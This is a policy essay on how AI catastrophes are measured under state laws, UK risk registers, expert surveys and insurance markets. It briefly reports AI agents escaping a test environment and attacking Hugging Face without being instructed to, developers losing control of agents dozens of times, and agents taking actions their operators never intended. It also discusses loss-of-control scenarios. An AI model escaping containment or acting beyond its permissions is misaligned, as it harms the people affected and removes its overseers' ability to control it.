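No American authority is publicly known to have found that an AI event met a statute's test for a catastrophe or critical incident. Of the three state laws, only California's is in force, so there have been few opportunities. In its only public decision, the emergency office found that an event did not meet the test. Developers may have reported other incidents to the office confidentially.

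### What a short record can rule out

These cases are good evidence of how the rules classify past harm. For example, SB 53's test depends on facts about the model as well as the size of the loss, so a $6.3 billion theft still has no definite result. The cases are much weaker evidence of how often AI will cause a catastrophe.

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that AI caused no catastrophe in the four years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. If the true chance were 10% a year, there would still have been a 66% chance of four quiet years (0.9^4). If it were 0.5% a year, the chance would have been 98% (0.995^4). Somebody who began by thinking these two rates equally likely should now put about 60% on the lower one:

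0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.66) ≈ 0.60

Four years of evidence change opinion only slightly, even though one rate is 20 times the other. The calculation also assumes that the risk stayed constant, but for most of that time models were weaker than today's, so the record may understate the current risk.

Incidents that do little damage can reveal more about future risk than costly ones. The CrowdStrike outage cost far more than the Hugging Face break-in appears to have, but it provides hardly any evidence about what AI agents will do. The break-in showed that agents could attack an outside company without being instructed to. A database that kept only events above a loss threshold would include the outage but omit the break-in.

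Many incidents of this kind also stay private. According to Xinhua's report on the complaint, OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. SB 53, as the state reads it, did not require even the Hugging Face attack to be reported, so a count of mandatory reports could miss all of them.

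## How governments and expert panels have rated AI on such scales

There have been so few AI incidents that placing AI on a risk scale depends mostly on judgement. The UK government has not published a score for AI itself, but two expert panels have rated AI risks. Taken at face value, their ratings would put some of these risks beside pandemics, in the worst part of the UK's risk matrix.

### A chronic risk in the UK

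The 2025 edition of the National Risk Register calls AI a chronic risk, so the government's main public assessment of it is a four-page chapter in the Chronic Risks Analysis. The chapter describes the risk but doesn't score it.

The UK government's chapter on AI concentrated on frontier models. The government listed harms that were already happening, such as biased decisions, fraud and the production of child sexual abuse material. It expected easier access to AI, particularly open-source models, to help less skilled attackers. It also linked AI to the acute risks of cyber attacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For the longer term, it was unsure how many jobs would disappear, and it warned that an arms race could make it harder for countries to agree on how to manage misuse. It also warned that AI might outpace safety measures, but the chapter didn't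 mention loss of control.

The government plans to publish a new analysis before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. That is a long wait if, as the chapter reports, the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months. At the slower rate, it would double 12 times in four years, an increase of about 4,000-fold.

In its 2026 guide to the register, the UK government still called AI a chronic risk but described how it makes some acute risks worse. For example, AI can automate cyber attacks, which makes them faster and lets less capable people launch them. The register's general entry for cyber attacks is rated as having a moderate impact and a 5–25% chance of happening within two years. That band is so wide that if AI tripled the chance of such an attack from 7% to 21%, the score would not change.

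### The question about loss of control

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition of the register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer for the Cabinet Office, Jarvis (2026) replied that the government keeps all the register's risks under review and already treats AI as a chronic risk, but he did not say whether the next edition would include such scenarios. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has a separate AI risk register that includes loss-of-control scenarios, but he did not describe them or give any scores for them.

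Another question was about how the government coordinates its preparations for a loss of control. In the reply, *Artificial Intelligence*, technology minister Narayan (2026) pointed to work by the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and to a fund of up to £27 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. He did not name any coordinating mechanism. The research could help to prevent an accident, but a local emergency planner wouldn't learn from it what to do during one.

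The new edition came out in July. The government's guide describes several additions, including a large digital failure and disruption to data infrastructure, but not loss of control. In September, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that AI agents had taken consequential actions over the summer that their operators hadn't intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had all reported such incidents. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced protective measures, so the February answer may no longer reflect the government's thinking.

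The register could keep AI on its list of chronic risks and still have a separate entry for a particular loss-of-control event, such as AI agents seizing a cloud provider's computers for a week. Climate change is also a chronic risk, but the floods and heatwaves it makes worse have their own entries.

The best argument against a separate entry for AI is that responders plan for consequences whatever the cause. A hospital without power needs generators whether a storm or an AI system cut the supply. This argument is mostly right for relief work but less convincing for ending the emergency, because an AI system that was still running, unlike a storm, might interfere with the engineers repairing the lines.

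### The Australian stress test

Australia has no national risk assessment, so the charity Good Ancestors used the UK's method for its AI Legislation Stress Test, published in August 2025. It surveyed 64 experts in fields including AI, cybersecurity, national security and law. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to an Australian government consultation, sets out the questions and many of the results.

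The experts estimated how likely each of five threats was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, defined as at least nine deaths or A$20 million in economic cost. They then rated how severe the harm could be if it happened, and whether the government's existing measures were adequate.

| Threat | "Likely or probable" (at least a 55% chance) | Potential harm of at least 41 deaths or A$200 million | Government measures inadequate |
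|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents, which cause harm through errors or fabrication | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| Unauthorised agent actions, which go beyond what the user wanted | 47% | 43% | 80% |
| Misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons | 33% | 77% | 84% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 93% |

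Fewer experts considered loss of control likely than any other threat, but 54% of the experts rated its potential harm as catastrophic, meaning more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in costs. 42% gave dangerous capabilities the same rating.

The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article about the project by its authors, put the panel's estimate for loss of control at 10–20% within five years. It described this risk as comparable in likelihood and consequence to the UK's assessment of pandemics. It also compared other AI threats with attacks on critical infrastructure and large-scale attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

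The comparison with pandemics mixes two different probabilities. The UK's 5–25% is the chance of the catastrophic pandemic scenario itself. The Australian 10–20% is the chance of an event that might kill only nine people. To get the chance of a catastrophe from loss of control, we would have to multiply it by the chance that such an event turns out to be catastrophic:

15% × 50% = 7.5%

That would still be in the same band as a pandemic. With less pessimistic inputs of 10% and 40%, the result would be 4%, one band lower. The 54% can't be used for this calculation because it is the share of experts who chose "catastrophic", not a probability that any of them gave for a catastrophe. The paper's comparison could therefore be right, but its published results don't establish it.

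The labels also differ from the UK's, although the death bands are the same. Good Ancestors calls 9–40 deaths "moderate", whereas the UK calls this "limited" and uses "moderate" for 41–200. A reader who saw only the label and assumed the UK's definition would think the experts had been asked about a much worse event.

A comparison with deliberate attacks needs estimates that cover the same period. The Strategist gave a 40–50% chance of serious misuse of dangerous capabilities within five years, but the UK rates malicious risks over two years. If the risk is constant, a 45% chance in five years is about 21% in two (1 − 0.55^0.4). The threat would then score 4 for likelihood on the UK scale, rather than the 5 it would get if the five-year figure were used unadjusted.

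It is also unclear whether the experts were rating a single event or all the events in a year. Good Ancestors' severity scale doesn't mention a period, but *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), Australians for AI Safety's press release for the project, describes the same bands as deaths per year. This makes little difference for a bioweapon, but unreliable agents would probably do their damage through thousands of small mistakes, which could total more than A$20 million without any single event that an emergency planner would notice.

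### The Delphi study of 272 experts

A much larger survey followed in 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This is meant to let them learn from good arguments without deferring to whoever is most senior. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland led the study, which had three rounds between September and November 2025.

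The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. They considered 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to weapons, but rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each risk, an expert distributed 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert with little concern about a risk might put 60 points on "minor" and two on "catastrophic".

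They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments keep their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table lists some of the highest averages.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
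|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment (systems pursuing goals that people didn't intend) | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Misalignment is the closest of these to loss of control. Even with mitigations, all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

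MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the study, argues that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action. The UK lives with a pandemic risk in the same range because nobody can eliminate pandemics. If the 10% figure is roughly right, it is reasonable to demand more of AI companies, because they choose to build their systems.

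### A million deaths or fifty

Saeri and colleagues give more than one million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm. SB 53's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, so the figures differ by a factor of 20,000:

1,000,000 ÷ 50 = 20,000

The money thresholds are much closer. The study's example is a loss of more than $100 billion, which is only 100 times SB 53's $1 billion. Dividing each money threshold by the matching casualty threshold gives $100,000 per death in the study and $20 million per person in the state laws. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic in the study even if it killed nobody and cost less than the world's insurers expect to pay for natural disasters in an average year.

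SB 53's two thresholds fall on different levels of the study's scale. Fifty-one deaths would be "substantial", which covers 1–99 casualties, whereas a loss of $1 billion would be "severe". The scale has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The researchers found in pilot tests that some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year, so they raised the catastrophic threshold to $100 billion but left "severe" ending at $10 billion.

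The study's figures also can't be treated as a minimum for the chance of a catastrophe under SB 53, even though the study's threshold is higher, because the study counts harm that accumulates over five years and intangible harm, such as the collapse of democracy. Three of the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations (environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power) don't resemble anything on SB 53's list of causes.

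Converting the thresholds to the UK's scale is easier. If a million deaths were spread evenly around the world, about 8,000 would be in the UK, well above the 1,000 needed for a catastrophic score. The UK's share of a $100 billion loss would be roughly £2 billion, which would score one level lower. The experts' 10% covers both outcomes and the intangible ones together, and it can't be divided among them.

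### Who answered

Both panels probably contain too many people who are worried about AI. Someone who thinks AI is mostly harmless is less likely to become an expert on its risks or to spend hours on a survey about them.

The Delphi researchers could track responses for two of their four recruitment channels. They invited 826 people this way, and 163 completed the survey. Suppose those 163 put the chance of some catastrophe at 20% on average, and the 663 who didn't take part would have said 5%. The average for everyone invited would be 8%:

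(163 × 20% + 663 × 5%) ÷ 826 ≈ 8%

The 5% figure is hypothetical, and people decline surveys for many reasons. But much of the remaining panel volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks, and selection bias could be stronger in those groups. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who nominate themselves may be unusually concerned, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject.

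They also cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. The experts may still be right, because skill at forecasting elections and wars over a year or two may not transfer to a technology changing this fast, and superforecasters may know much less about what the models can do.

The two surveys share contributors, so they don't independently confirm each other. Saeri contributed to the Australian stress test, according to Australians for AI Safety, and Greg Sadler led the stress test and is a listed author of the Delphi study. Many of the Delphi study's listed authors also served on its panel. Good Ancestors also campaigns for an Australian AI law, which is a reason to check how it describes its data, though not to dismiss the data.

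The panels' ranking of threats has some outside support. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey *AI and the Future of National Security*, which collected responses between April and July 2026, 72% of respondents put misuse by adversaries among the top three AI threats to American national security. The Australian experts made access to dangerous capabilities their top priority, and the Delphi panel rated weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities near the top. Agreement about which threats are worst helps in deciding what to work on first, but it doesn't make a particular percentage more accurate.

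### What they were picturing

The UK's water scenario specifies what fails, how large an area loses its supply and how quickly companies must provide an alternative. "Loss of control" is much vaguer, and Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) says policymakers have to act without a shared understanding of what the term means in practice.

Good Ancestors defined it as an AI lab losing control of a model, for example because the model copies itself, improves itself or gets past containment measures. OpenAI's agents arguably met that definition in July 2026, less than a year after the survey, when they left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They aren't known to have injured anyone. An expert who pictured something like this could reasonably have rated the harm as limited, while another who pictured a model copying itself across the world's data centres could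 have chosen "catastrophic", even if they agreed about how likely each event was.

This may explain some of the spread in the Australian results. While 54% of the experts rated the potential harm from loss of control as catastrophic, about a quarter did not expect it to reach even 41 deaths or A$200 million. Some people will also take "potential" to mean the typical outcome, and others the worst one.

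The Delphi study has a similar problem with its categories, since an AI model that helps somebody make a bioweapon could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". The researchers also kept their description of pragmatic mitigations short to avoid anchoring the experts on a number, so one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another a licensing system. The drop from 21.5% to 12% is therefore weak evidence of what any actual policy would achieve.

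Even some of the lowest ratings seem too high. The 24 risks include exposure to toxic content and AI systems that work less well for some groups of people. The experts gave each of these at least a 5% chance of catastrophe within five years, even with mitigations. That makes sense only if they were thinking of intangible harm or were reluctant to give the catastrophe category no points. People dividing points among several categories often put a few in each.

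### Averages without a track record

An average can also hide disagreement within a panel. If one expert in ten gives a catastrophe a 90% chance and the other nine give it 1%, the average is 9.9%, although no expert gave a figure close to that. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, most of all for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment. Three rounds of discussion did not resolve the disagreement.

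The study's 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. It reflects how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. If the whole field is too pessimistic or too optimistic, the true figure could easily lie outside this range.

If, as the panel estimated, 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by September 2030, the expected number that do so is at least 1.8, whether or not the risks are related. If they were independent, the chance of at least one causing a catastrophe would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9^18). Saeri and colleagues warn against calculating this combined chance, because they did not ask about the risks jointly and the outcomes are probably correlated. If none of the 18 has caused a catastrophe by then, that will be some evidence that the panel was too pessimistic, but correlated risks could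 all fail to cause one even if the estimates were right.

Comparisons with other forecasts are inconclusive. The researchers wrote that their results were within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms, which is loose agreement. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030, but one of them defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths. Willis and colleagues declined to give a number for AI, which makes their assessment harder to criticise but less useful for setting a budget.

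The ratings are also getting old, since both panels answered in 2025, before the agent incidents of the following summer. In his September statement, Narayan cited AI Security Institute tests showing that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that pace, the length grew about fivefold in the year between the start of the Delphi study and his statement. He said the newest models were well ahead of the trend.

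### Registers already use judgement

The UK already scores other risks that are hard to estimate. It relies on officials' judgement to score terrorist attacks, and it gives "disease X", which has not been identified, a 5–25% chance and a catastrophic impact. The fact that a loss of control of AI hasn't happened yet is therefore not a good reason to refuse to score it.

Disease X is arguably not so unfamiliar. Since 1918, four pandemics have each killed well over 1,000 people in the UK. Four in 108 years gives roughly a 17% chance of at least one in any five-year period, which is within the government's band. Officials therefore know how often such pandemics arrive, even without knowing which pathogen will come next, but they have no comparable record for AI.

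But the register also includes a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, which the 2026 guide puts in the 1–5% band. No country has started a nuclear exchange by mistake, so that score must rest on judgement about near misses, arsenals and how governments behave. AI agents now have a record of near misses too, although it is shorter and much of it is private. The UK's practice of having outside experts challenge each score would work just as well for loss of control, and officials would first have to write down a specific scenario.

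The case for including an AI scenario doesn't require much confidence in the panels. Suppose the Delphi panel's estimate for misalignment is 1,000 times too high, so that the true chance of catastrophe within five years is 0.017% instead of 17%. That is about 1 in 29,000 per year, still above the 1 in 100,000 that officials once generally required for a risk to enter the assessment. The likelihood score is more sensitive to error. If the estimate were only ten times too high, correcting it would move the risk down a band, from 5–25% to 1–5%. This matters less for planners, whose main task is to prepare for the scenario at all. But if a law imposed duties on developers only above a 5% chance, whether those duties applied would depend on whose estimate the law used.

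## What insurers' treatment of AI shows

Unlike experts who answer a survey, insurers lose money if their estimates are wrong, so their decisions about AI are a different kind of evidence. Since 2025 many American insurers have asked regulators for permission to refuse AI claims. A few specialists have begun to sell AI cover, but with limits far below the $1 billion in the state AI laws.

### Exclusions with no minimum loss

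Many American insurers build their policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which, like PCS, belongs to Verisk. In July 2025 ISO published six forms that exclude generative AI from liability policies, according to Insurance Business' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. The forms come in three versions and took effect in January 2026. The table follows Verisk's description, as reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026).

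| Form | Claims it removes if they arise from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as libel) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can "create content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from Big "I", a trade association for insurance agents. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) objected that this definition groups a chatbot that only returns text with an agent that moves money.

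Verisk's description includes no minimum loss, so an insurer that adopts CG 40 47 could refuse a $5,000 claim as well as a $5 billion one. These are therefore not catastrophe exclusions. Cyber insurers do use catastrophe exclusions, for example for state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure.

Some insurers have gone further than ISO. W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 think-tank paper, points out that a business could lose cover because someone suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

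More than 60 insurance groups, including Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway, have filed for AI exclusions, by CSIS's count. State regulators have approved over 80% of the requests. Insurance Business reported 4,078 filing records, 3,955 of them for types of policy that contractors and small businesses commonly buy.

But a filing only gives an insurer permission to use the exclusions, and AIG, which obtained that permission, has said it has no current plans to use them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Jergler that nobody will know how widely insurers use the exclusions until policies come up for renewal. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most existing policies don't mention AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies like these,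 for which insurers have not priced the risk. In Britain, some insurers are instead resolving the ambiguity by adding explicit AI cover (Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*).

CSIS also reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, that compares 14 AI risks with eight types of business policy. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That probably overstates how far insurers have withdrawn cover because of AI, since an employment policy would hardly pay for a patent dispute even without AI. When the association published the table in October 2025, businesses could still get cover for bodily injury and damage to physical property. Those are the harms closest to what the state AI laws count, and CG 40 47 would remove cover for both.

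### The cover on sale

The new AI policies are narrow. Munich Re pays if an AI system performs worse than an agreed standard. Testudo covers lawsuits over generative AI. AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own models, but not companies that only use a service such as ChatGPT. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) requires customers to pass an audit against its own safety standard, with new tests every quarter.

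The table compares some of the amounts CSIS reports with California's $1 billion threshold.

| Amount | Size | Share of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Highest limit from the specialist Armilla | $25 million | 2.5% |
| Highest limit from AIUC | $50 million | 5% |
| OpenAI's reported cover for emerging AI risks | Up to $300 million | 30% |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | 150% |

Anthropic agreed to pay its settlement from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its owner. A captive can buy reinsurance, but its owner still bears any risk that isn't reinsured, so a captive adds little to the amount outside insurers are willing to risk.

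Even a high limit may be of little use if the contract doesn't specify what counts as one loss. Suppose a company's chatbot gives 1,000 customers bad advice, each mistake costs the company $20,000, and its policy has a deductible of $25,000 per loss. The insurer owes nothing if these count as 1,000 losses, but nearly $20 million if they count as one. Insurers of the World Trade Center had billions of dollars at stake in a dispute over whether the attacks on the two towers were one event or two. Trout and colleagues recommend settling such questions in advance, for example by agreeing whether similar errors caused by one bad dataset count as a single loss.

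### Ten thousand firms and one model

The low limits are easier to understand from the point of view of an insurer with many customers. Suppose it covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because its AI system fails. The expected loss is

10,000 × 1% × $1 million = $100 million

This is true whether the firms fail independently or all use one model that has a 1% chance of failing everywhere at once. The two portfolios differ in almost every other way. The last two rows of the table are based on the assumptions that the insurer must hold enough money to survive a 1-in-200-year loss and that its investors want an 8% annual return on that money.

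| | Independent failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | $100 million | $100 million |
| Ordinary year | $80–120 million | Nothing |
| 1-in-200-year loss | About $127 million | $10 billion |
| Capital needed beyond the expected loss | $27 million | $9.9 billion |
| Cost of that capital per firm | $216 | $79,200 |

If failures were independent, the insurer could make a profit by charging each firm a little over $10,000. With the shared model, it would have to charge each firm about $89,000 to cover a 1% chance of paying out $1 million, and few firms would buy that. It could instead cut the limit to $50,000 per firm, which would reduce its worst loss to $500 million but leave each firm to bear 95% of a $1 million loss.

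Real portfolios lie between these extremes. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply over 80% of the models businesses use. If the 10,000 firms were split evenly among three models that failed independently, the 1-in-200-year loss would fall to about $3.3 billion. Many application developers also keep a backup model from another supplier, which would reduce the loss further. But a weakness common to all current models could make the three fail together. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that exploit such weaknesses, but none has yet caused a major loss.

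The 1-in-200-year standard can also exclude a shared failure. Suppose each firm's 1% risk consists of a 0.9% chance of failing alone and a 0.1% chance that everyone fails together. The expected loss is still about $100 million, but the 1-in-200-year loss is only about $116 million, less than if all the failures were independent. The $10 billion loss is still possible, but it falls outside the standard because it is now a 1-in-1,000-year event.

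Accumulation can occur without a fault in a model. Trout and colleagues note that a single court ruling could make thousands of policyholders liable for things their AI systems had been doing all along. Such a ruling could be a catastrophe for insurers even though it isn't an "incident" in the ordinary sense.

### What an exclusion is evidence of

Both portfolios have the same average loss, yet an insurer would insure one and refuse the other. An exclusion is therefore evidence that a risk is correlated or hard to price, but not that it is large.

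The reasons insurers give mostly fit this reading. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said insurers can't afford for one AI provider's mistake to turn into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". The Geneva Association judged generative AI against nine standard criteria for insurability and found that it failed three. CSIS lists the maximum possible loss and insurers' lack of information about their customers among the failures, but is inconsistent about whether the third is the frequency of losses or their average size. Either would be hard to estimate. Incidents in which AI produced false content have cost from C$812, for a refund policy invented by Air Canada's chatbot, to many millions.

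AIG's explanation is the closest to a statement about size. AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI is a wide-ranging technology and that claims are likely to increase, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. But claims could increase simply because more businesses use AI, and a growing number of ordinary lawsuits doesn't make a catastrophe more likely.

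Equally, the absence of an exclusion does not show that a risk is small. Before September 2001, insurers included terrorism cover at no extra charge without having established that the risk was negligible.

Exclusions could also distort the record of AI disasters, because the more AI losses insurers exclude, the fewer AI catastrophes will appear in their own data. If a faulty model cost businesses $2 billion but exclusions left only 10% of that insured, the insured loss of $200 million would fall short of PCS's $250 million threshold for a cyber catastrophe.

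### Loss scenarios and the $100 billion disaster

Insurers can't price accumulation without some idea of how a shared failure would unfold. In July 2026 Trout and colleagues urged modelling firms and regulators to start building formal loss scenarios for AI, echoing a call from the House of Commons Treasury Committee. They want each scenario to define the event, explain how losses spread from one policyholder to another, and estimate the 1-in-100-year or 1-in-250-year loss. Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have already done this for cyber attacks. The US Treasury could help with little extra work, since it already asks insurers to model a terrorist attack every year and could choose one that involves AI.

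Trout and colleagues roughly estimate that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years, as insurers withdrew cover, businesses stopped adopting AI and investors sold their shares.

The estimate of several trillion dollars is based on an analogy with cyber scenarios and the September 11 attacks rather than a model, and the attacks suggest a much smaller number. By the paper's own figures, they destroyed lives and property worth $56 billion and cost about $150 billion in all, or 2.7 times as much. At the same ratio, $100 billion in direct losses would lead to a total cost of $270 billion. A total of several trillion would require a far worse panic, which is possible given how much American growth now depends on investment in AI. But the estimate is mostly about how investors and insurers would react, rather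 than what AI might do.

According to the same paper, insurers use "catastrophic" for losses of roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to be able to absorb disasters up to the low tens of billions, with some strain. California's $1 billion threshold is well within that range, and disasters that need government money are at least ten times larger than the threshold.

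### Copying nuclear insurance

The most developed proposals for those larger disasters copy the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which divides the cost of a nuclear reactor accident in the United States into three layers. The table applies Trout and colleagues' approximate figures to a hypothetical $20 billion accident.

| Who pays | Size of the layer | Share of a $20 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $500 million | $500 million |
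| All reactor operators together | $13 billion | $13 billion |
| Government | The remainder | $6.5 billion |

Operators pay for the second layer after an accident, so each has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. They also inspect one another through an industry body. That body once told a utility's board and regulator about warnings the utility's chief executive had ignored, and he was dismissed as a result.

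Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed similar rules for the developers of frontier models. Developers would be liable without proof of fault, up to a cap, and nobody else in the supply chain could be sued. They would also have to carry insurance, because a company that would go bankrupt at $50 billion of damage otherwise has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $100 billion or $1 trillion. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes the same problem. Trout adds that the developers who most underestimate the danger are likely to be the most successful, and that insurance premiums would make them pay for the risk in advance.

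These rules would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", which Trout defines as events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The definition is wider than California's "catastrophic risk" in that it includes near misses. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify. Trout suggests that the criteria could include a monetary threshold, particular technical failures or damage to critical infrastructure, but does not specify the numbers.

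CSIS supports a layered backstop but doubts that the nuclear version can simply be copied. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, so there is little doubt about whether one has had an accident. A flawed AI model could cause losses in thousands of businesses that have no regulator in common. CSIS therefore wants the law to specify in advance what kind of model failure qualifies, how large the combined loss must be and who certifies the event, much as the Treasury Secretary certifies terrorist attacks. It cites the drug company Merck's dispute with its insurers as a warning. They disagreed over whether a 2017 cyber attack was an act of war, with about $1.4 billion at stake, and didn't settle until 2024.

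The second layer would also work differently for AI. A $13 billion bill comes to $130 million each when split among a hundred reactors, but $2.6 billion each when split among five AI developers. The developers would owe this money just after a disaster that had probably destroyed much of their market value. Their ability to pay could fail at the same time as their models, which is another form of accumulation.

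*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government charge developers a risk-based fee for each large training run, to address disasters too large for any private insurer to cover. If officials valued a disaster at $1 trillion and experts thought a training run added a 1 in 10,000 chance of it, the fee would be $100 million. Trout criticises the nuclear scheme's fees for depending only on a plant's maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run the plant more carefully.

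Honest estimates are hard to get because developers would save money by understating the risk. Trout would survey independent experts as well as developers, and reward answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents had predicted. Under certain assumptions, respondents then do best by answering honestly if most others do too. But honest experts can still be wrong, and a tenfold error in the probability would produce a tenfold error in the fee.

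The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will grow as one did for cyber attacks. CSIS replies that if they are right, a government backstop would never be used and would cost nothing. But a promise to pay for the worst disasters can make companies less careful before anyone collects on it, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the terrorism programme has had this effect. The best counterargument is that governments would probably rescue a vital industry anyway, so they may as well charge for the promise and attach conditions to it.

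### Whether insurers would make AI safer

Supporters of compulsory insurance hope that insurers would also act as inspectors. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues from the history of cyber insurance that they would not. In 2012 the American government hoped that insurers would find out which security measures worked and reward companies that adopted them. But companies hid most attacks, so insurers had poor data. They relied on questionnaires and set prices mainly by a customer's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often paid the same premium. Insurers did not expect the surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many premiums.

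Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives insurers more credit, arguing that their nervousness about cyber attacks helped make multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers sometimes require it, but point out that a customer can truthfully say on the insurer's form that they use it and still leave some old accounts unprotected.

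Trout bases the case for expecting better results on how much insurers compete. A cyber insurer that insists on a thorough inspection may lose the customer to a rival that doesn't. Nuclear insurers pooled their money and had few rivals, and operators had to buy the insurance, so inspectors could be demanding. This suggests each side may be right about a different market. The thousands of businesses that use AI resemble the customers of cyber insurers, while the handful of companies that build frontier models are more like reactor operators.

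Even for those few companies, an inspector would need to know what to look for. Schwarcz and Wolff argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that there is little agreement about which safeguards work, beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers rely on frequent technical tests instead of past claims, partly because the length of tasks that agents can complete is doubling about every four months. The plan is reasonable, but Trout now works for AIUC, which sells both the insurance and the standard that customers must meet. Schwarcz and Wolff would prefer that governments require incident reports, audits and tests from the start, and they praise California for choosing disclosure over liability.

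That choice makes insurance less likely to help. Weil and Arnold (2025) told California's expert group that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company has little reason to insure against harm it will never have to pay for. SB 53 limits its penalties to $1 million, so a developer would buy $1 billion of cover mainly to protect itself against ordinary lawsuits.

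## Which AI harms the single-event model misses, and how definitions could change

A cyber insurer can treat thousands of small losses as one event if they share a cause. The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois have no such rule. They count only the harm from a single incident, with one threshold for the number of people harmed and another for the amount of monetary damage. At least four kinds of AI harm fit this single-incident model badly, and they need different remedies.

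### Harm with no single event

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. Decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system pursuing a goal its makers didn't intend. Accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Most earlier writers had the decisive kind in mind. The philosopher Toby Ord came very close to a single-incident rule when he explicitly reserved the word "catastrophe" for a single decisive event and excluded combinations of events that are merely bad in sum.

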